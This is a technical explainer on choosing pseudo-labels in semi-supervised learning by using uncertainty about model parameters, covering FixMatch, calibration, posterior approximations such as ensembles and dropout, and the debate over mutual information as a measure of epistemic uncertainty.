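# Using uncertainty about model parameters to choose unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning

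## Learning from labeled and unlabeled examples

Semi-supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from a small set of labeled examples and a much larger set of unlabeled ones. A labeled example is an input paired with the right answer, such as an X-ray with a radiologist's diagnosis or a photograph with the name of the animal in it. Labeling takes money and expert time, while unlabeled inputs are cheap, so a project may have a few hundred labeled examples and a hundred thousand unlabeled ones. Supervised learning uses only the labeled examples, but semi-supervised methods also try to learn from the rest, most often by letting the model label them.

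A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabeled example and that is then used as a training target. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so the method's designer has to decide which ones to use. The usual criterion is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its most likely class. Another is uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. If several settings of the weights fit the labeled data equally well but give different predictions for an unlabeled example, there is reason to doubt its pseudo-label, even if the individual predictions are confident.

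### The self-training loop

Self-training is the simplest way to use pseudo-labels. One round consists of fitting a model on the labeled set, using it to predict classes for the unlabeled set, selecting some of those predictions, adding the selected examples to the training set with their predicted classes, and fitting again. The next round starts from the enlarged set. The model that produces the pseudo-labels is often called the teacher and the model that trains on them the student, though the two may be the same network at different times.

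*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) is a well-known early example of using labeled and unlabeled data together, in this case to separate the senses of ambiguous words. For "plant", the collection of texts held 7,538 unlabeled occurrences. Yarowsky chose one seed word for each sense, "life" for vegetation and "manufacturing" for factory, and labeled the occurrences that had one of them nearby. This gave 82 examples of the first sense and 106 of the second, and left 98% of the occurrences unlabeled. A classifier fitted to these 188 examples picked up further clues, such as "animal" for vegetation and "equipment" for factory. Yarowsky ran it over the whole collection, added to the training set every occurrence that it classified with a probability above a threshold, and refitted it, repeating these steps until the unlabeled remainder stopped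 changing. By then the seed words were no longer the strongest clues. Accuracy in tests exceeded 96%.

Yarowsky's procedure could also correct a label using the other labels in the same document, a safeguard that most later versions lack. A word almost always keeps one sense within a document, so a lone "factory" label among many "vegetation" labels was probably a mistake.

The idea is thirty years older. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a simple machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder showed that when the machine's own output replaces the teacher, it no longer converges to that detector, but in any practical case it performs almost as well.

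*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the method to deep neural networks. It used every unlabeled example, without selecting among them, and took the most probable class of each as its label, recomputed at each update of the weights. A coefficient that rose from zero during training set how much the pseudo-labels contributed to the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000 labels.

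Today's networks are often pretrained on millions of images. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) finds that pretrained vision models still benefit from unlabeled data, but need a method designed for them. The paper's proposed method is again self-training, with pseudo-labels merged from several pretrained models.

### Why unlabeled examples can help at all

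Unlabeled examples help train a classifier only if the distribution of inputs is related to the classes. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024) state the two usual assumptions in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*. Under the low-density separation assumption, examples lie in dense regions with sparse regions between them. Under the cluster assumption, points within the same dense region share a class. If both hold, the boundary between classes should run through the sparse regions, and unlabeled examples show where those are. For example, if each of two clouds of points contains one labeled point, many lines separate the two labeled points, but only a few of them avoid cutting through a cloud.

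Pseudo-labels move the decision boundary toward regions with few examples. Training a network on its own predicted classes makes its predictions more extreme, which lowers their entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With 600 labeled digits, Lee found that the average entropy on unlabeled digits dropped from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Few points then remain near the boundary. But entropy also falls when the predicted class is wrong, as when a network becomes more confident that a cat is a dog. Where classes overlap in a dense region, moving the boundary out of that region adds errors.

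### Consistency regularization and FixMatch

Another way to use unlabeled inputs is consistency regularization, which penalizes a model for changing its prediction when the input changes in a way that should not affect the label. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after a flip or a small shift, so we can train the model to make the same prediction for both versions without knowing the label.

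Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, joined this idea to pseudo-labeling in a form that became a standard point of comparison. For each unlabeled image $u_b$, the network first sees a weakly altered copy (a flip and a shift) and gives class probabilities $q_b$. If the largest of these reaches a threshold $\tau$, the corresponding class $\hat q_b$ becomes the pseudo-label. The network then trains to predict that class from a heavily distorted copy $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ of the same image. If the largest probability falls short, the image contributes nothing at that step. The loss over a batch of $\mu B$ unlabeled images is

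$$\ell_u=\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\mathbb{1}\bigl(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\bigr)\,H\bigl(\hat q_b,\;p(y\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving low probability to the target class, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An ordinary loss on the labeled images completes the objective. In most of the experiments $\tau$ was 0.95.

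On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached an error of 5.07% with 25 labels per class, compared with 41.92% for training on the labels alone with the same strong distortions. With four labels per class, the errors were 11.39% and 64.53%.

Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold, on one choice of 250 labeled images:

| Threshold | Unlabeled images accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Test error |
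|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A stricter threshold gives cleaner pseudo-labels but fewer of them, and raising it past 0.95 did not lower the test error further. The difference between the last two rows is probably too small to mean much, since results over five different choices of 250 labels had a spread of 0.33 points. The acceptance figures describe the end of training, when nearly all predictions pass the threshold; early on, most fall below it. A threshold of 0.95 does not suit every dataset. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Sohn and colleagues used 0.7.

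The threshold alone does not explain the results. When Sohn and colleagues trained on weakly altered copies instead of heavily distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. They still thought selection could be improved, and named better calibration and uncertainty estimation as a promising direction.

### How confident mistakes spread

Suppose a team has 100 human labels, ten for each of ten classes. After the first round of training, the model is confident enough to label 1,000 unlabeled images, and 10% of these pseudo-labels are wrong. In the second round, the model trains on 100 wrong labels alongside the 100 human ones. Overall, 1,000 of the 1,100 labels are right, and the errors might be harmless if they were random.

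Models rarely make mistakes at random, though. Suppose 100 of the accepted images show cats and the model has labeled 60 of them as dogs. The training set now has 50 correctly labeled cats, ten labeled by people and 40 by the model, and 60 mislabeled ones. After refitting, the model will tend to call such cats dogs with more confidence than before, so more of them will pass the threshold in the next round. The loop can't correct this because it adds no new human labels.

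In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself has predicted. They measured the network's certainty on wrongly classified images by how far its predicted probabilities departed from an even spread over the classes. This certainty rose sharply during training.

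Naive pseudo-labeling gave a validation error of 11.40% with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 52.44% with 500. With 500 labels, it apparently did worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. Training on the 500 labels alone gave a test error of 43.64%, although that run used additional data augmentation, so the comparison is rough. With 500 labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains on average one image labeled by a person. Arazo and colleagues put at least 16 labeled images into every batch and used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Either change alone left the error above 30%, but together they reduced it to 13.68%.

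Both remedies change the training procedure without changing which examples are used. The naive version used every unlabeled image, with the network's full probabilities as the target, so the experiment shows how bad unfiltered pseudo-labels can be but not how much a good filter would help. Any selection method also has to improve on training that already resists the bias. How well it resists depends on the network, and with the same two changes another common architecture still had an error of 29.50% until the team added dropout (switching off random units during training) and color distortion.

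### Calibration

We can expect a confidence threshold of 0.95 to limit errors to at most about one in twenty accepted pseudo-labels only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

The common summary measure is the expected calibration error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width according to their confidence and comparing, in each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions:

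$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for higher confidence. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, and 18 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.45. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.80. Weighting each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the predictions gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11%. The upper bin matters most for pseudo-labeling because a threshold rule uses only confident predictions. In that bin, the average confidence implies an error rate of 5%, but the actual rate is 20%. A single average over all bins can hide such a gap.

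Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets they tried. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.53%, while a five-layer network of an older design had 4.85%. They explain this partly by the fact that a large network can keep lowering its loss by raising its confidence after it classifies all its training examples correctly. Semi-supervised learning seems especially prone to this overconfidence because a network can easily fit a few hundred labels perfectly.

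Guo and colleagues also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. It reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. But the constant must be fit on held-out labeled data, and in their CIFAR experiments they set aside 5,000 labeled images for validation, twenty times the 250 that FixMatch trained on.

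Newer network designs are better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined calibration with later ImageNet models, and the literature review in *VOLTA* (2026) describes Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the usual convolutional layers, as both highly accurate and well calibrated. However, a design that is well calibrated on a standard test may not be when the network has few labels and trains on its own predictions.

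### Uncertainty about the parameters

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.95 are wrong, and we cannot tell which ones from their confidence. Temperature scaling does not solve this problem because, with two classes, it does not change the ranking of examples by confidence. Recalibrating therefore has the same effect on selection as changing the threshold. A method needs other information to separate correct pseudo-labels from incorrect ones that have the same confidence.

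Ordinary training produces one setting of a model's parameters, although a small labeled set is usually compatible with many. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with the posterior, a probability distribution over all settings given the labeled data, with more weight on settings that explain the labels well. The posterior predictive is the average of all the settings' predictions, using these weights. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, for instance by averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts.

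The posterior can be used to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and remains however well the parameters are known. For example, a sloppy digit may be a 4 or a 9, and every plausible setting of the parameters gives roughly even odds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters, and more labeled examples could reduce it. For example, given a photograph of an animal unlike anything in the labeled set, one plausible setting may predict a dog with confidence 0.97 and another a cat with the same confidence. The confidence of a single network can reveal that the digit is ambiguous, but it doesn't reveal the uncertainty about the animal, because the pseudo-label passes the 0.95 threshold under either setting.

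*In all LikelihoodS* (2023) points out that most criteria for selecting pseudo-labels rely on a single fitted model. Using many models requires more computation, and the approximations may be poor. Does accounting for uncertainty about a model's parameters lead to better selections than using confidence alone?

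## Measuring how much plausible models disagree about an example

To use parameter uncertainty when selecting pseudo-labels, we need a score for each unlabeled example that rises as plausible parameter settings disagree more about it. Bayes' rule defines which settings are plausible through the posterior distribution. In practice, a method draws a few networks that roughly represent the posterior and computes the score from their predictions.

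### From Bayes' rule to an average prediction

Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $D$ for the labeled data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which settings are plausible before anyone has seen a label, and for networks it is usually a bell curve that favors small weights. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in $D$. The denominator $p(D)$ is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. In symbols, the posterior predictive for a new input $x$ is

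$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Suppose only three parameter settings exist, all equally plausible at first, and they give the observed labels probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Their posterior weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their probabilities that an unlabeled photograph shows a dog are 0.97, 0.03 and 0.50, the posterior predictive probability of "dog" is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64. Ordinary training would keep only the setting that fits best and output 0.97.

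A real network has far too many settings for this sum. A million weights with only two possible values each would already give $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ terms. The integral has no closed form either, because the network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, and $p(D)$ is another integral over the same weights. Drawing settings at random from the prior does not help, since almost all of them fit the labels badly.

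If we could draw $M$ settings from the posterior itself, a plain average of their predictions would approximate the integral. Let $p_{m,c}$ be the probability that the $m$-th sampled network gives to class $c$. The averaged prediction is

$$\bar p_c=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,c}.$$

The approximations below are different ways of obtaining those $M$ networks.

### Ways of drawing plausible networks

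The posterior, which gives the plausibility of each parameter setting, has many peaks. Some peaks differ only in the order of the hidden units, so their networks compute the same function, but others contain networks that make different predictions on new inputs. Training with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights moves the parameters toward one peak. A method that samples only around that peak misses any disagreement between peaks.

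Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, trained with dropout. At prediction time, dropout stays on and the input passes through the network $T$ times, each with a different random set of units switched off. *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Few-shot Text Classification* (Mukherjee and Awadallah, 2020) explains the justification, which comes from Gal and Ghahramani. The randomly masked weights form an easily sampled distribution that approximates the posterior. The ideal approximation has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. All $T$ masked networks share the same trained weights, so they cover only one mode of the posterior. Their spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses.

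The method adds no computation to training but multiplies the computation needed for prediction. Running 30 passes on each of 50,000 unlabeled examples takes 1.5 million passes in every round of self-training. Mukherjee and Awadallah found this too slow, so in each round they estimate uncertainty only for a random subset of the unlabeled examples.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network $\hat\theta$, at the top of its hill. It fits a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, to the shape of the hill there:

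$$q(\theta)=\mathcal N\bigl(\hat\theta,\Lambda^{-1}\bigr),\qquad \Lambda=-\nabla^2_\theta\log p(\theta\mid D)\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}.$$

The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the posterior falls steeply from its peak, because the labels constrain the weights there, and wide in directions where the posterior is flat. The weight samples are drawn from this Gaussian. The matrix $\Lambda$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so users simplify it or apply the method to only some of the layers. The Gaussian describes only one peak of the posterior, and it is a poor approximation if that peak is far from bell-shaped.

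A variational last layer is cheaper still. Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, keep an ordinary network up to its final layer and replace the fixed weights of that layer with a Gaussian distribution $q$. Training adjusts the distribution to maximize the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(Y\mid X;\theta)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr),$$

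where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels. The first term rewards weights that fit the labels, and the second penalizes a distribution that moves far from the prior. To score an image, the network computes its internal features once and then applies $M$ sampled versions of the last layer, which costs little more than a single pass. But all the samples share the same features. If the features do not distinguish a fox from a dog, no draw of the last layer can.

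Deep ensembles look for several peaks of the posterior distribution over parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) describes training the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. With five members, training and prediction both take five times as much computation, and self-training repeats this in every round. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that the computation required usually limits ensembles to between five and ten networks.

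Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta_g$, and updates it from the weights $\theta_f$ that are being trained. Loh and colleagues use two versions. Stochastic weight averaging takes the plain mean of the $n_a$ earlier settings and the new one, and an exponential moving average lets old settings fade:

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\frac{n_a\theta_g+\theta_f}{n_a+1},\qquad\qquad \theta_g\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_g+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_f.$$

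With $\gamma=0.999$, each update contributes 0.1% of the new average. Earlier work justifies stochastic weight averaging as an approximation to a kind of ensemble collected along one training run, but Loh and colleagues know of no such formal link for the moving average. Weight averaging may give better pseudo-labels, but it doesn't measure disagreement, because both versions output a single prediction from one pass.

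| Method | Training runs | Cost of scoring one example | Part of the posterior covered | Measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $T$ full passes | one hill | yes |
| Laplace approximation | 1, plus a curvature estimate | $M$ full passes | one hill | yes |
| Variational last layer | 1 | one pass, plus $M$ last layers | one hill, last layer only | yes |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ full passes | several hills | yes |
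| Weight averaging | 1 | one pass | one training run | no |

The members of a deep ensemble differ only because of random choices in training. They may cover several hills of the posterior, but nothing makes them do so in proportion to each hill's plausibility, so they are not a sample from the posterior. Jain and Bates asked how much of the epistemic uncertainty a deep ensemble captures, using the bootstrap as a reference. The bootstrap refits the model many times on randomly reweighted versions of the training data. They proved that its estimate approaches the Bayesian one as the data grow, provided that the model class contains the truth and other standard conditions hold. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the random seed. A deep ensemble captures only the seed part, but in their experiments this was most of the total.

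Young (2026) is more skeptical in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. For ensembles that fit one training set exactly, Young derives the variance of the predictions for a new input $x_\star$ as $\alpha^2\lVert P_Nx_\star\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_Nx_\star$ is the part of the input that the training data leave unconstrained. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty even though the data haven't changed. This matters less for a method that only ranks examples, because $\alpha^2$ scales every example's variance equally and leaves the order unchanged. A method that uses a variance cutoff would have to adjust it to $\alpha$.

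### Turning several predictions into a score

Once we have $M$ sets of class probabilities for an unlabeled example, several scores are available. The confidence of the averaged prediction is $\max_c\bar p_c$, and the class that attains it, $\hat c$, becomes the pseudo-label. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c\bar p_c\log\bar p_c.$$

Both depend only on the average, so neither registers whether the sampled networks agree. Two other scores do. The standard deviation across samples looks at the probability of the chosen class,

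$$s=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\bigl(p_{m,\hat c}-\bar p_{\hat c}\bigr)^2},$$

and the mutual information score uses all the classes:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

It subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged one. To see why the difference measures disagreement, start from the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's prediction and the mean, and split the logarithm:

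$$\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c p_{m,c}\log\frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}
=\frac1M\sum_m\sum_c p_{m,c}\log p_{m,c}-\sum_c\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m p_{m,c}\Bigr)\log\bar p_c.$$

The first term on the right is minus the average entropy. In the second, the bracket is $\bar p_c$, so the term as a whole equals $H(\bar p)$. The sum is therefore $I$. Since a divergence is never negative, neither is $I$, and it is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. Rearranging gives the split of total entropy:

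$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Researchers usually treat the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it would remain on average even if we knew which network was right, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still lists this split as standard for choosing examples to label, declining to answer and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

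Suppose four sampled networks classify two images as A or B. For an ambiguous image, all four give class A a probability of 0.80. For a disputed image, three give class A a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.23.

| Score (entropies in nats) | Ambiguous image | Disputed image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of class A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.23 |
| Confidence of the average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
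| Predictive entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected entropy | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.33 |

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. For the disputed image, each of the three predictions of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.056, and the prediction of 0.23 has an entropy of 0.539. The average is (3 × 0.056 + 0.539)/4 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.32 nats of the total entropy come from disagreement.

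Mutual information is also the expected drop in uncertainty about a parameter after one observation, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) derive in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. In the example, the parameter is which of the four networks is right, and each starts with a weight of 25%. If a person labels the disputed image as B, Bayes' rule raises the fourth network's weight to 96%. If the person labels it as A, that weight falls to 7%. The entropy of the four weights falls on average from 1.39 nats to 1.06, and this drop of about 0.32 nats equals the mutual information. For the ambiguous image, neither label changes the weights.

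But the disputed image's pseudo-label is no more likely to be wrong than the ambiguous image's, at least if the four networks represent the posterior fairly. The averaged prediction gives class A an 80% chance for both images. If a method uses only one of the networks, then three times out of four it would give the disputed image a confidence of 0.99 and accept it at a threshold of 0.95, but it would never accept the ambiguous image. Averaging the networks' predictions is enough to fix this. Disagreement scores are useful beyond the average only if the approximate posterior is flawed, or if we care how training on the example will change the model.

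Variance splits the same way as entropy. Mukherjee and Awadallah write the total variance of a prediction as the variance between the sampled networks plus the average variance within each. With two classes, the total is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 0.16 for both images. For the disputed image, 0.108 of this is between the networks and 0.052 is within them, while for the ambiguous image all of it is within them.

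Entropy and variance need not rank examples alike, however. Take two networks that give class A probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 for one image, and 0.79 and 0.99 for another. The standard deviation is 0.10 each time, but the mutual information is 0.020 nats around the average of 0.50 and 0.062 around the average of 0.89. With two classes, a good approximation when the networks differ only a little is

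$$I\approx\frac{s^2}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

The denominator shrinks as the average nears 0 or 1. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) attributes the same effect in its per-class version of the score to the curvature of entropy, which is 100 for a class with an average probability of 0.01 and 2 for one with 0.50. Candidates for pseudo-labels mostly have averages near 1, where mutual information and standard deviation differ most, so a threshold tuned for one is little help in setting a threshold for the other.

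### What a handful of samples can miss

These formulas become exact only with many samples. If a quarter of all plausible networks would label an image B, five independent draws will include none of those networks 24% of the time, and the estimated disagreement will be close to zero. With ten draws, the chance falls to 6%. The estimated mutual information is too low on average because entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average over a finite sample tends to be lower than that of the true average. The expected-entropy term is unbiased.

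Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that with $N$ networks and $C$ classes, the mutual information cannot exceed $\log(\min(C,N))$. Five networks can therefore reach at most 1.61 nats on a problem with 100 classes, where the largest possible entropy is 4.61 nats.

A second limit affects confident predictions, the ones that matter for pseudo-labels. Suppose that 2.5% of all plausible networks are certain an image belongs to class B and the rest are certain of A. The total entropy is 0.117 nats, and all of it is mutual information. Four networks can't reproduce this, because a single network certain of B would already be 25% of the ensemble. If three networks are certain of A and the fourth gives it a probability of 0.90, the total is again 0.117, but 0.081 of it is expected entropy and only 0.036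 is mutual information. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other arrangement of four predictions with the same total has higher mutual information. So when a small ensemble is confident overall, most of the remaining uncertainty will count as noise in the data, whatever its source. Adding networks reduces the problem but takes more computation.

### Whether mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty

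Researchers also dispute whether mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty, even when computed exactly. Wimmer and colleagues checked it against a list of properties that such a measure ought to have, including that it should be highest when the learner knows nothing. With two classes, a common way to represent complete ignorance is to treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1, and the expected entropy is 0.72. Mutual information reaches its maximum when half the networks in the posterior are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, although a learner with this posterior already knows that the label involves no chance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

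This objection matters less for pseudo-labeling than for methods that rank unlabeled examples by mutual information alone. In the case of complete ignorance, the averaged prediction is 0.50, so any reasonable confidence threshold rejects the example regardless of its mutual information.

Wimmer and colleagues also expect epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if all the plausible predictions shift by the same amount. Mutual information violates this, as the comparison of the pair 0.40 and 0.60 with the pair 0.79 and 0.99 showed. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) is among the papers that respond by replacing entropy with the variance of each class's probability, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) does the same because variance avoids the violations.

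One of the listed failures looks like a mistake, though. Wimmer and colleagues say that mutual information can fail to rise when the plausible predictions spread out around the same average, and *An Isotropic Approach* repeats the claim. Spreading the predictions around a fixed average leaves the total entropy unchanged and, because entropy is concave, cannot raise their expected entropy, so the mutual information cannot fall. Wimmer and colleagues' example moves the average from 0.70 to 0.50, so it does not test the claim.

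*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) answers the shift objection by deriving measures of disagreement from loss functions, which set the penalty for a prediction once the outcome is known. Each loss produces its own measure. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, leads to mutual information, and squared loss leads to variance. The paper proves that a measure ignores shifts only if its loss is quadratic, so requiring this property means choosing squared loss over log loss. Log loss is a natural choice in semi-supervised learning because cross-entropy on a pseudo-label is log loss. Mutual information would therefore be consistent with the training loss, but this does not show that it picks better examples.

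Another objection concerns the expected entropy, the other half of the split. It is supposed to measure noise in the data, but the networks used to compute it may be poorly informed. Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner with no data, whose total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two are on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves nothing for noise, even when the labels are noisy. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise. Semi-supervised learning starts with few labels, so it is close to the case where they trust the split least.

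Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to calling mutual information reducible uncertainty. They argue that it only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor because it relies on the model's own predictions of those data. For example, if a coin has unknown bias and all biases are equally plausible, the total entropy of the next toss is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is 0.19. Enough tosses will remove all 0.69 nats if the coin always lands heads, but none if it is fair. The 0.19 figure is right only as an average over coins drawn from the prior.

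Mutual information works well in active learning, where a model picks the examples that people should label next. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, it beat predictive entropy, even though entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They suggest that mutual information succeeds because it estimates a short-run quantity, the information that the next label will provide about the parameters. In tests on simple models with exact posteriors, it estimated that quantity more accurately than the long-run one. This explanation assumes that a person supplies the true label, which doesn't happen in pseudo-labeling, so success in active learning is only weak evidence that mutual information is a suitable score for selecting pseudo-labels.

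Young goes further, with an example in which more data from the training distribution never help. Every training input is of type 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. Inputs of type 1 all have the same label, fixed by a hidden bit that has no effect on type 0. For a type-1 input, the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many type-0 examples we collect. A single labeled type-1 example reduces it to zero. Young concludes that mutual information differs from "the part that more data would remove", and that calling uncertainty reducible makes sense only if we say which data we could collect. A hospital that labels X-rays only from adults could face a similar problem with its unlabeled X-rays from children.

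Alamri and colleagues extend the point beyond data to computation and model size. In their simulations, the smallest networks remained more uncertain than they should have been, however many examples they received. Wider networks removed this excess, which the usual reading would attribute to noise. They also found that an overconfident network can become more uncertain with more data while its predictions get closer to the truth. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise argue that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model used for the analysis. A coin toss is random in most models but would be largely predictable in one that included the coin's full physical state.

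In a 2026 paper quoted by Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argue that the supposed failures of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". The table of definitions in ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* includes other frameworks, based on the number of models that a learner treats as fitting the data, on the disagreement among those models, and on the distance from the examples seen in training.

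Models can agree about an example even when it is far from the training data. Four networks may all give an unfamiliar image a 0.99 probability of being a dog because they learned the same misleading cue from the same few labels. The mutual information and the standard deviation are then zero, and the confidence passes any usual threshold. In the decomposition by Alamri and colleagues, such an error appears in a separate term that compares the averaged prediction with the true label distribution. Computing that term requires labels from outside the model.

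## What Bayesian reasoning says about labels a model gives itself

The scores described so far all start from a posterior fitted to the labeled examples. For an ordinary classifier, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior even after adding thousands of unlabeled examples. Unlabeled data can help only through some further assumption.

### Why an unlabeled input usually leaves the posterior unchanged

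A classifier describes labels given inputs, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A complete description of the data also needs parameters $\mu$ for the inputs themselves, for example for how often each kind of photograph turns up. Let $X_\ell$ and $Y_\ell$ be the labeled inputs and their labels, and $X_u$ the unlabeled inputs. Seeger (2009), in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, considers the usual case in which the prior treats the two sets of parameters as independent, so that $p(\theta,\mu)=p(\theta)\,p(\mu)$. The posterior then splits into two factors:

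$$p(\theta,\mu\mid X_\ell,Y_\ell,X_u)\;\propto\;\bigl[p(\theta)\,p(Y_\ell\mid X_\ell,\theta)\bigr]\;\bigl[p(\mu)\,p(X_\ell,X_u\mid\mu)\bigr].$$

The unlabeled inputs appear only in the right-hand bracket, which does not contain $\theta$. Integrating over $\mu$ turns that bracket into a constant, so the posterior over $\theta$ depends only on the labeled data. Even unlimited unlabeled inputs, which would determine $\mu$ exactly, would not change this posterior. *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling* (Liang, Mukherjee and West, 2007) extends the argument to predictions, which also stay the same.

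Suppose only two hypotheses about the parameters are left. Hypothesis 1 has a posterior weight of 0.8 and gives class A a probability of 0.9 for some image. Hypothesis 2 has a weight of 0.2 and gives class A a probability of 0.3. Without a label, the likelihood of each hypothesis is the sum of the probabilities it gives to the possible labels, which is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for hypothesis 1 and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 for hypothesis 2. The likelihoods are equal, so the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

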